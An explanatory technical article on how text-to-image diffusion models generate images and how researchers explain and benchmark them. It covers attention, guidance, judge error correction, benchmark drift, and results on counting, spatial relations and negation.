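# Explaining Large Text-to-Image Models: Methods, Tests and Results

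## How text-to-image models work and what an explanation of one can be

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Well-known examples are Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, Black Forest Labs' FLUX and the image generator inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train a neural network on pictures and captions from the web, rather than writing rules for what a cube looks like or how the word "on" affects its position. Whatever rules the network follows end up spread over its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0 has 1.1 billion weights and was trained on 5 billion image-caption pairs.

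*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone. When a text-to-image model draws a red sphere that should have been blue, nobody can find the reason by reading its code. Research on explaining these models tries to find such reasons, and most of it depends on knowing how the models generate images.

### From a prompt to a picture

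Most of the text-to-image models that researchers have analyzed are latent diffusion models, which have a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, and Stable Diffusion follows it.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Other models use T5, a Google language model trained on text alone. FLUX.1 uses both. Its developers published the code without technical documentation, so *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design from the code. In that reconstruction, T5 supplies one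 vector per token and CLIP supplies a single "pooled" vector for the whole prompt. A token's vector depends on its neighbours, so the vector for "cube" can include information about "red". Colours and objects can therefore get mixed up before image generation starts.

The denoiser works on a small grid of numbers, called the latent, rather than on pixels. Developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into the latent and a decoder restores the picture from it. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which turns 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each into 32 by 32 cells with four values each, reducing the number of values by a factor of 48. FLUX.1 keeps 16 values per cell.

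To make a picture, the software fills a latent with random noise, determined by a seed number that the user or the software picks. The denoiser uses the noisy latent, the current step and the text vectors to estimate the noise. A sampling rule removes part of that noise, and the same denoiser runs again on the result. Tang and colleagues used 30 steps per image. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. The same prompt, settings and seed produce the same cube and sphere again. A different seed may give another camera angle, another background, or a picture with no sphere at all.

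### How training shapes the denoiser

Training runs the process in the other direction. The developers compress a captioned picture to its latent $z_0$, pick a step $t$ at random and mix in noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$, a number between 1 and 0, sets how much of the picture survives at step $t$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy latent $z_t$ is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. At the highest step, $T$, almost nothing of the picture is left. The denoiser has to work out the noise from this mixture, and training adjusts its weights to make the following loss small:

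$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\;\right]$$

In this formula, $y$ is the caption, $\tau(y)$ is the set of vectors that the text encoder computes from it, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the true and predicted noise. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pictures, captions, noise and steps.

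Two details of this loss affect how to interpret the denoiser's output. First, the denoiser estimates all the noise in the latent, not only the portion that the latest step added (*Generative Models*, 2026). Second, it cannot recover the exact noise, because many different pictures could lie behind the same noisy grid. Training instead rewards it for predicting the average noise given that grid (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Early in generation, the prediction therefore blends many possible cubes on many possible spheres.

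A noise estimate is also an estimate of the finished picture. Solving the noising equation for $z_0$ gives

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and training a network to predict the clean picture directly is mathematically equivalent, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows. A researcher can decode $\hat z_0$ at every step and watch at which point the cube turns red.

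For generation, the classic sampling rule, which Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, set out, moves from step $t$ to step $t-1$ like this:

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta\right) + \sigma_t\,\eta$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is the share of signal that each noising step keeps, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these shares up to step $t$. The last term adds a little fresh noise $\eta$, with strength $\sigma_t$. A sampler of this type reproduces the same picture only if the seed also fixes this fresh noise.

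Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a variant called rectified flow. The noisy latent lies on a straight line between picture and noise, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the direction of that line, $\epsilon - z_0$, called the velocity. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) shows that the velocity loss can be rewritten as a noise-prediction loss that weights the steps differently. Much of what holds for noise predictors therefore also holds for velocity predictors, with a change of formula.

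### How the prompt gets into the picture

In Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, the text reaches the image through cross-attention, an operation that many layers of the denoiser contain. Rombach and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

The term $\varphi(z_t)$ denotes the layer's activations, one vector for each patch of the image. Three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn patches into queries $Q$, and tokens into keys $K$ and values $V$. The product $QK^{\top}$ ($\top$ swaps rows and columns) compares every patch with every token, and dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a query vector, keeps the results in a moderate range. The softmax function then converts each patch's comparisons into positive weights that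 add up to 1. If a patch has weight 0.6 on "cube" and 0.3 on "red", it receives a mixture made mostly of those two tokens' values. Attention heat maps are made from these weights and show where in the picture a word had the most weight.

Cross-attention alone tends to follow the prompt too loosely, so nearly all systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developers now and then replace the caption with an empty one, written $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to denoise with and without a prompt. At each generation step they run it both ways and combine the two predictions:

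$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y)) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

This equals the prediction with the prompt plus $w$ times its difference from the prediction without one. A larger $w$ makes individual images better but the set of images less varied. Peebles and Xie write the guidance scale as $s = 1 + w$, so "no guidance" means $s=1$ in their paper and $w=0$ in the original. FLUX.1 instead takes the guidance strength as an input to the network.

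Guidance has a simple formula, but it complicates explanation. Half of the network's runs use no prompt, and these runs also affect the picture. A strong red in the picture may also be due as much to the multiplier $w$ as to anything the network computed about cubes.

### U-Nets, diffusion transformers and chat models

Until about 2023 the denoiser was almost always a U-Net. This network passes the latent through a series of convolutional blocks, which combine neighbouring cells, while shrinking the grid to a small "bottleneck". A second series of blocks enlarges the grid again. Shortcuts called skip connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Attention layers sit between the convolutional blocks, with cross-attention for the text. This structure is convenient to explain because its parts have distinct roles, the text enters at known places, and the text vectors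 stay the same from the first layer to the last.

Diffusion transformers replace the U-Net's convolutions with a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Peebles and Xie cut the latent into square patches and turned each patch into a token for the transformer to process. Their largest model produced better images than earlier U-Nets on a standard ImageNet test, though it took category labels as input rather than free text. Esser and colleagues adapted the design to text prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, and *SHIFT* (2026) notes that modern systems increasingly use such transformers.

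How text enters the model depends on the architecture. Stable Diffusion 3 puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets every token attend to every other, with separate weights for text and image. Information flows in both directions, so the vector for "sphere" changes from layer to layer as the image forms. FLUX.1 starts with similar "double-stream" blocks, then passes the joined sequence through 38 "single-stream" blocks, in which text and image share weights. At the end, the model discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens (*FLUX.1 Kontext*, 2025). Going by the grid sizes Greenberg reports, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image has 4,096 image tokens, alongside up to 512 text tokens.

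Methods developed for U-Nets need rework here because there is no separate cross-attention table to read. The weights from image to text are part of a larger table, and they no longer add up to 1 because each image patch also attends to other patches. In FLUX.1, the prompt also affects the image by a second route. The model adds the prompt's pooled CLIP vector to the time-step and guidance signals, and the sum adjusts how the blocks process tokens, an influence that attention weights do not record.

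Generators built into chat models differ even more. OpenAI (2025) describes the image generator of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as autoregressive, unlike the DALL·E models, which used diffusion. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, each depending on those before it, as a language model writes a sentence. A purely autoregressive generator therefore has no series of noisy latents to inspect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) adds that the generator is embedded deep in the chat model's architecture and can draw on everything the chat model has learned. Systems outside the generator also affect what the user sees. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI lists classifiers that can block a request before generation and others that check the picture afterwards.

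### What counts as an explanation

The question "Why is the sphere red?" can call for a local or a global explanation. A local explanation accounts for the red sphere in one picture, generated from a particular prompt and seed. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, such as a tendency to give two objects the same colour. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) also distinguishes explanations of a single attribute of the output, such as the sphere's colour, from explanations of the whole output, a distinction that was never needed for classifiers. In practice, nearly all useful explanations of pictures cover single attributes, since no one could take in the reasons for every detail.

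Post-hoc explanation methods examine a finished model. Another approach is to build the model so that its workings are easier to follow from the start, for example by making it route its output through named concepts. Post-hoc methods dominate for large text-to-image models because few research groups can afford to train one.

The most important distinction is between correlational and causal evidence. Suppose researchers find a number inside the denoiser that is high whenever the cube comes out red. This correlation doesn't show whether the number causes the red or merely accompanies it. The researchers can test this by setting the number to zero and generating again with the same prompt and seed. If the cube turns grey and the rest of the picture stays the same, they have causal evidence. They still need to interpret it carefully, because a crude intervention can push the network into a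 state that never occurred in training, and the cube may lose its colour for that reason alone. Attention heat maps are correlational evidence until someone intervenes on the attention. The same is true of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, which are directions in the activations that ideally stand for one visual concept each.

All of this is meant to make an explanation faithful, which Schneider defines as precisely reflecting the model's reasoning process. An explanation can easily be plausible, meaning understandable and convincing to its reader, without being faithful. If someone asks a chat model why it made the sphere red, it will return a fluent paragraph, but that paragraph may not describe the computation that coloured the sphere.

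### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

Early research on explaining models focused on classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for each label. A standard method measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for "cat". One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, computes this for all pixels at once and produces a map of the pixels that most affect the score.

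An explanation of a classifier can start from its score for a label such as "cat", but a text-to-image model outputs only a picture, and a picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 colour values. Schneider describes a classifier's label as one decision and a generated artefact as containing many. Tang and colleagues rejected gradient methods for Stable Diffusion as intractable because they would need a backward pass through all the denoising steps for every pixel. A single backward pass is enough if a researcher first chooses one score for the whole picture, such as an object detector's confidence that it contains a red cube. This takes a lot of memory, however, and the explanation is then partly about the detector. Guidance doesn't supply a ready-made score either. Ho and Salimans point out that, for trained networks, the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt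 is in general not the gradient of any classifier, although it resembles the gradient of one that rates how well picture and prompt match.

Randomness also complicates explanation. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-to-image model as a function from a text to a probability distribution over images, so each picture is a single draw from that distribution. Fixing the seed makes the draw repeatable and lets two prompts start from the same noise. But what holds for one seed may fail for the next, so a claim about the model needs to be tested on many seeds. Tang and colleagues also found in pilot experiments that even minor perturbations led to significantly different images. If deleting "red" also moves the cube to the left and changes the lighting, a pixel-by-pixel comparison will show a large difference without showing how the word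 affects colour.

Generating an image in thirty steps with guidance takes sixty runs of the same network, two per step, and each step's output becomes the next step's input. If a layer helps to place the objects at step 3 and sharpens their edges at step 27, no single description of its function covers both. To intervene carefully, researchers have to specify the steps as well as the component. A change at an early step also passes through all the later ones, which may amplify or correct it.

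Researchers have adapted some older methods to diffusion models. Lakhani and colleagues list versions of two classifier techniques, Grad-CAM and RISE. Zhang and colleagues say only that white-box methods, which use a model's internals, can't be carried over directly from ordinary deep learning.

### What each level of access permits

Which questions a researcher can put to a model depends on what its owner has released.

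| Access | What a researcher can do | Questions this permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts, collect images, vary wording and (where the service allows it) seed | How often does the cube come out red? Which word changes the picture when one leaves it out? What does the model draw when the prompt leaves a detail open? | The image generator in ChatGPT |
| Weights | Read activations and attention, compute gradients, change or remove components | At which step and in which layers does "red" take effect? Which components does the colour depend on? Does adding a direction to the activations turn the cube green? | FLUX.1 |
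| Training data | Search images and captions; with the weights as well, estimate influence; with enough computing power, retrain without chosen images | Is this picture a near copy of a training image? Which images did it depend on? Would the model still draw it without them? | Stable Diffusion |

Some models offer one level of access without another. Black Forest Labs has published weights for FLUX.1 but, as Greenberg notes, has not disclosed the dataset, so the questions in the last row cannot be answered for one of the most studied newer models. The most heavily used generators allow only queries, which rules out most of the methods that could provide causal evidence about a model's internals.

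### What researchers have studied so far

A systematic review from Cardiff University gives the best count of this work. Lakhani and colleagues searched four literature databases, and also used the AI research assistant Elicit, to find work on the interpretability of diffusion models since 2020. They found 1,489 records, kept 64 after removing duplicates and screening abstracts and then full texts, and added 17 more, found mainly by following citations. Of these 81 studies, 35 analyse latent space, which here covers both the noisy latents and the network's internal activations. Another 16 concern data attribution, and 14 (15 in the review's own classification tree) concern denoising dynamics, meaning how the picture develops over the steps.

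The second of these labels, attribution, covers three kinds of study. In the review's breakdown, ten of the 16 attribution studies trace outputs to the input, mostly the words of the prompt. Only five trace them to training data, and one identifies which type of model made a picture. Across all the reviewed studies, 35 use Stable Diffusion's U-Net, and most of the others use different U-Nets. Diffusion transformers appear in four.

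The reviewers' selection rules affected these results. They excluded work that treats the diffusion model as a black box, which ruled out studies that rely on queries alone. Only 38 per cent of the included studies deal specifically with text-to-image generation. The search ended on 28 March 2025, three days after OpenAI published its description of image generation in GPT-4o and before most of the work on FLUX and other diffusion transformers appeared.

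## Testing behaviour systematically with prompts

Anyone who can send prompts to a text-to-image model can measure how often it gets something wrong. Most explanations begin with this measurement, because a researcher who wants to know why a cube comes out in the wrong colour must first find out which prompts cause the error and how often.

### From a hypothesis to a failure rate

A systematic test starts with a hypothesis that generated images could disprove, for example that the model gets a cube's colour wrong more often when the prompt names a second colour. The researcher then writes prompts that differ only in this respect, such as "a red cube and a sphere" and "a red cube and a blue sphere". If the second prompt also mentioned a table and a window, nobody could tell whether extra errors came from the second colour or from the longer list of objects. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo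 and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to negation by pairing prompts such as "the backpack is above the parking meter" and "the backpack is not above the parking meter", which name the same objects and make the same number of statements.

The model also has to receive the prompt as written. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) describes instructing DALL·E 3 to use each prompt unchanged, because GPT-4 sometimes revises prompts before the image model gets them.

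A single pair of prompts shows little about how a model handles colours in general, and the number of possible prompts is unlimited, so most researchers fill templates with words from fixed lists. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, produced 640,000 counting prompts this way, from 1,600 object categories and the numbers 1 to 100. Even a set this large represents only prompts built from its templates. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) makes the same point about automatic scores, which show only that images satisfy the constraints an evaluator can recognise, on that benchmark's prompts. A 30 per cent failure rate on random pairs of objects therefore cannot be taken as the failure rate on the prompts users write.

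Running both prompts on the same seeds usually makes the comparison more precise. If a service hides the seed, the researcher can only generate more images. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measures the noise in scores on the GenEval 2 benchmark. With one image per prompt, the standard deviation due to chance was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for a small FLUX.2 model. Averaging four seeds per prompt reduced these to 0.6 and 1.2 points.

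A person, an object detector or a model that answers questions about images then judges whether each picture is correct. Correctness is often debatable, even for a task as simple as counting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, had two people label the same pictures independently. When both considered the objects countable, their counts matched 98 per cent of the time. But for pictures of traffic lights, they agreed on whether the objects were countable in only 86 per cent of cases, because generated traffic lights merge, blur and lose their edges.

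The researcher must also choose what to count. Elfatairy and colleagues report both the share of images that satisfy the whole prompt and the share of prompts for which at least one of four images does. The two can differ widely. If each image independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 76 per cent of the time.

The last step is to report uncertainty. Suppose the cube comes out red in 12 of 20 pictures when the prompt names a second colour, and in 16 of 20 when it does not. The rates are 0.6 and 0.8, which looks like support for the hypothesis. For a success rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ pictures, the Wilson interval is

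$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. It runs from 0.39 to 0.78 for the first prompt and from 0.58 to 0.92 for the second. Overlapping intervals do not by themselves rule out a difference, but the interval for the difference, which one can compute from the same numbers by Newcombe's method, runs from −0.08 to 0.44 and so includes zero. The test has not established that the second colour matters.

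Using the same seeds for both prompts would not make this result strong evidence. In the most favourable case, four seeds give a red cube only when the prompt omits the second colour, and no seed does the reverse. Four fair coins all land on the same side one time in eight, so the evidence would still be weak. If the true rates are 0.6 and 0.8, the researcher needs about 80 independent pictures per prompt for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Drawing conclusions about colours other than red and blue would also require many more prompts.

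### How judge errors distort a comparison

More pictures do not help against a judge that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe such a judge: its sensitivity, the share of correct pictures it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect pictures it rejects. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge reports on average

$$q = \mathrm{sens}\cdot p + (1-\mathrm{spec})(1-p)$$

Take a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, and two models with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.9. For the weaker model the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 correctly and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 by mistake, which makes 0.62. For the stronger one it reports 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. A true gap of 30 points has shrunk to 21. Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction:

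$$p = \frac{q + \mathrm{spec} - 1}{\mathrm{sens} + \mathrm{spec} - 1}$$

For the weaker model this is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.6, as it should be. But dividing by 0.7 also makes the interval around each rate about 1.4 times as wide. The researcher also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from pictures that people have labelled, which adds more uncertainty.

Li and colleagues measured this effect on 6,240 images they generated with Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, two models with public weights. The prompts asked for a specific number of objects, such as chairs, cell phones, drawers or turbine blades. People labelled every image, and the researchers then tested several question-answering models as judges on 2,280 of them, using different instructions. Every combination of judge and instructions gave a smaller difference between the two image models than the human labels did, by 7.5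 to 25 percentage points.

When they added a third model, Z-Image, all four set-ups they tested ranked Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from people. Under the formula, a judge that does better than chance and makes errors at the same rate for every model can narrow the gap between two models but not reverse it. A reversal requires error rates that differ between models, or random variation in the sample. For example, a judge might accept 95 per cent of the correct pictures from an older model but only 75 per cent of those from a newer one with an unfamiliar style, and wrongly accept 20 per cent of the bad pictures from both. True rates of 0.8 and 0.9 would then become 0.80 and about 0.70. The correction still works in such a case, but only with a separate sensitivity and specificity for each model.

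The traffic-light pictures show how such differences arise. People found 88 per cent of Qwen-Image's countable, but only 16 per cent of FLUX.2-dev's. A judge that must always return a number cannot reject the uncountable ones. Allowing rejection leads to other errors. One judge correctly counted a dresser's six drawers when the instructions asked only for a number, but rejected the same picture when they also allowed rejection. Stronger judges still made errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the right number of leaflets for only 60 per cent of the countable clover pictures. The human labels came from the paper's own authors, so they are not a neutral standard either, though a second and a third set of labels changed the overall results little.

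### The first tests of DALL·E 2

Systematic testing of this kind grew out of much simpler trials. Soon after OpenAI released DALL·E 2, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried fourteen prompts, generated ten images for each, and judged the results themselves. For five prompts, at least one image was fully right, but no prompt had ten fully right images. They argued that the proper measure depends on the use, since an artist who picks one candidate cares about the best of ten, whereas safety-critical applications must meet a much higher standard.

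The prompts were chosen to expose suspected weaknesses, so these numbers don't measure performance on ordinary prompts. The exercise was valuable for the hypotheses it suggested. When prompted for an oil painting of a couple in a downpour "with no umbrellas", DALL·E 2 included an umbrella in five of ten pictures. It also had trouble with numbers and with relations between objects. One prompt, for a donkey playing tug-of-war against an octopus, produced no pictures, apparently because the letters "war" triggered a content filter.

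In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested how well DALL·E 2 depicts relations between objects and agents. They took 15 relations from research on human perception and development, eight physical (such as "in", "on" and "under") and seven involving an agent (such as "pushing" and "helping"). For each relation, they randomly picked five pairs from a list of twelve objects and agents, with a few restrictions, which gave 75 short prompts. DALL·E 2 generated 18 images per prompt, or 1,350 images, and 169 people recruited online marked the ones that matched the prompt.

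On average, 22.2 per cent of these judgements were positive, with a 95 per cent interval from 18.3 to 26.6. The researchers averaged over prompts. The 18 images from one prompt share its difficulty, so treating all 1,350 images as independent would have given too narrow an interval, about two points either way. The share of positive judgements was 17 per cent for physical relations and 28 per cent for relations involving agents.

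The averages hid large differences between prompts. People accepted 87 per cent of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" and 11 per cent for "a monkey touching an iguana". A model that had learned what "touching" means should not depend so heavily on who touches what. Conwell and Ullman suspected that children and bowls occur together in training images, so the model could get the picture right without using the relation. They could not check this because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. They also suspected that their raters were somewhat generous, since one robot touching another could pass for "helping" if the prompt used that word.

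### Automatic judges

So many models appeared after 2022 that paying human raters to evaluate them cost too much. The existing CLIPScore compares CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, but its single similarity score does not show which part of the prompt went wrong. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector instead. Its 553 prompts follow six templates: one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, an object with a given colour, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects with different colours.

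For the prompt "a red cup and a blue bowl", an object detector looks for a cup and a bowl in the picture. The program cuts out each object, paints its background grey and uses CLIP to pick the best-fitting colour from a list. To check positions, it compares the centres of the boxes around the objects. A picture passes only if it matches every part of the prompt. In 2023 the program's verdicts matched people's on 83 per cent of pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 88 per cent. On counting, its agreement with people was 22 percentage points higher than CLIPScore's. Known sources of error included objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art. The best model of the time put objects in the right position in 15 per cent of pictures and gave both objects the right colours in 35 per cent.

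T2I-CompBench, also published in 2023 by Huang and colleagues, covered more kinds of attributes and relations and used a different automatic measure for each category. A language model wrote some of its prompts, and not all of them are testable (one is about the flavours of an aged wine).

Question-answering judges handle a wider range of prompts. In a method called TIFA, a language model splits the prompt into $N$ questions with expected answers $a_i$, such as "What colour is the cube?" and "red". A visual question-answering model looks at the picture and returns answers $\hat a_i$, and the score is the share that match:

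$$\mathrm{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

VQAScore turns the whole prompt into one question, "Does this image show {prompt}?", and uses the probability that a visual question-answering model assigns to "Yes" as the score. The score reflects the model's confidence, but doesn't identify which parts of the prompt the image failed to match.

The wording of a question affects how well a judge agrees with people. Elfatairy and colleagues compared judges with labels from three people on each of 600 images. For "a non-wooden bench", they asked either whether the bench was wooden (right answer: no) or whether it was non-wooden (right answer: yes). All eight question-answering judges agreed less with people under the second wording, by up to 18.8 points on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. The researchers' own judge, built from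 a detector, a depth estimator and similar parts, scored 72.0. Only one of the eight scored higher, at 74.3, and only under the first wording.

### Benchmarks that drift from human judgement

A judge that agrees with people on today's images may not agree with them on images from later models. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this for the original GenEval, by then a standard measure in papers announcing new models. They ran its 553 prompts on eight models released between 2022 and 2025 and collected 23,226 human annotations, three per image.

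For Stable Diffusion 2.1, GenEval's automatic score was 44.8 per cent and the human score was 42.5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model, the automatic score was 75.4 and the human score was 93.1. This gap of 17.7 points is much larger than the two- or three-point improvements that papers often report on the benchmark. Drift also changed the order of models. Bagel, an open model, had a higher automatic score than Gemini, but its human score was more than five points lower. When a language model first expanded the prompts into detailed descriptions, Gemini's human score rose to 96.7, which left the benchmark almost no room to measure further progress.

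The detector was trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which toothbrushes mostly appear in bathrooms or in people's hands. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled it a bird. Better image models produce more of these unusual but correct pictures, which the old detector marks as wrong. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar result for a later system: of 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as wrong, GPT-5.5 rated 190 as correct. That audit covered only the failures, so it doesn't show how many bad pictures had passed. In *SANEval*'s (2026) comparison with human ratings, the scores from both GenEval and an extended T2I-CompBench had a correlation of about zero with people's ratings. The paper's new method reached only 0.22.

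Kamath and colleagues built a harder replacement with 800 prompts, each containing three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, relations or numbers. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms. Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses one question per atom and averages the probabilities of the right answers. In a FLUX.1 picture for this prompt, five atoms were right but both numbers were wrong. The ordinary average was 0.71, close to the share of correct atoms. The geometric mean, which a single very low value pulls down, was 0.01, which is sensible because the picture as a whole did not match the prompt.

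The geometric version scored a correct picture higher than an incorrect one 94.5 per cent of the time, against 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. Its absolute values are less reliable. It gave Gemini 44.6 per cent on whole prompts, where people gave 31.0. For verbs such as "chasing", the judge's average score was 31.4 and people's was 65.0, so the automatic score alone would have made models look far worse at verbs than they were.

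The drift continues when question-answering models replace detectors. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three generations of a judge model. Each agreed well with people on image models older than itself, but progressively less on newer ones. Soft-TIFA showed less of this decline, though it may decline as much over a longer period. Developers can also tune models to a fixed benchmark's known prompts. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) addresses this by continually generating new prompts, but its rankings still depend on the judge.

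Human raters therefore remain the reference, though an imperfect one. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found reliability and transparency problems in how papers of the time used human raters. Even when raters are careful, an automatic judge will disagree with them on many pictures. In a check of 1,200 items, *UniGenBench++* (2025) counted 168 disagreements between its Gemini judge and the human consensus, and the judge was too strict in 95 of them.

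### Counting, relations and negation in 2025 and 2026

Scores on GenEval 2 fall quickly as prompts grow. People judged 84 per cent of the atoms in Gemini's pictures to be right, but only 31 per cent of whole pictures. Much of this gap arises because a picture is right only if all its atoms are. If each atom had an independent 0.84 chance of success, a three-atom prompt would succeed about 60 per cent of the time, and Kamath and colleagues measured 58. For ten atoms the same calculation gives 18 per cent, but they measured 4. Atoms may interfere with each other in long prompts, or long prompts may contain more of the difficult kinds, such as numbers and relations, and the total score is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

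In *Imag-Eval*, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) addressed a related confusion between long prompts and prompts that ask for a lot. They defined "compositional load" as the number of objects plus the number of constraints on them, so five blue apples count as five objects and five colour constraints. Earlier research with the TIIF-Bench benchmark had found that longer versions of a prompt lowered accuracy. However, more than 90 per cent of the long versions that Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque analysed also asked for more things, such as a texture or an atmosphere.

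In a regression that included both load and length, an increase of one standard deviation in load was associated with a fall of 0.36 standard deviations in counting accuracy, while length had almost no effect. Spatial relations, size and colour showed the same pattern more weakly. For emotions, length had an effect but load did not. The benchmark also rates cohesiveness, meaning whether every object is complete and physically plausible. Gemini 3.1 Flash, the best model overall, failed this test in 32 per cent of pictures, some of which may have satisfied every word of the prompt. The results are limited because each prompt had only one seed and raters could see from the file names which model had made a picture.

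The following scores are percentages from human raters in both studies. GenEval 2's last column covers materials and patterns as well as colours.

| Model | Test | Counting | Spatial relations | Colour or attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Kamath and colleagues | 29 | 16 | 42 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Kamath and colleagues | 56 | 37 | 68 |
| Qwen-Image | Kamath and colleagues | 70 | 60 | 86 |
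| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Kamath and colleagues | 70 | 70 | 91 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque | 17 | 34 | 16 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque | 56 | 69 | 88 |
| Z-Image Turbo | Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque | 55 | 79 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque | 70 | 73 | 96 |

FLUX.1-dev scores 37 per cent on spatial relations in one test and 69 per cent in the other. The tests use different prompts and scoring rules, so neither score is a general measure of this ability. Within each test, newer models do much better than Stable Diffusion XL, and counting remains harder than colour.

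The table covers only small numbers. Wadhwa and colleagues found that accuracy declines sharply as the requested number rises, and that all nine systems and methods they tested, five of them commercial, did poorly above 50 objects. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), people counted exactly the requested number in 21 per cent of Qwen-Image's pictures when the prompt asked for 12 to 30 objects. The count was right in 37 per cent of pictures where the objects stood in a complete grid and in 13 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the model sometimes reaches a large number by drawing rows and columns. An automatic counter, Meta's SAM 3, matched people's counts on only 55 per cent of Qwen-Image's pictures and missed 2.5 objects on average, so automatic scores for large numbers partly reflect the counter's own errors.

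Some negation prompts are too easy to pass. A model that ignores "not" will still succeed on "a cup that is not flying", because cups rarely fly, and a model can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore chose attributes that the object could plausibly have and required every named object to appear. They tested eleven model configurations, all with public weights, on 4,800 prompts, generating four images per prompt.

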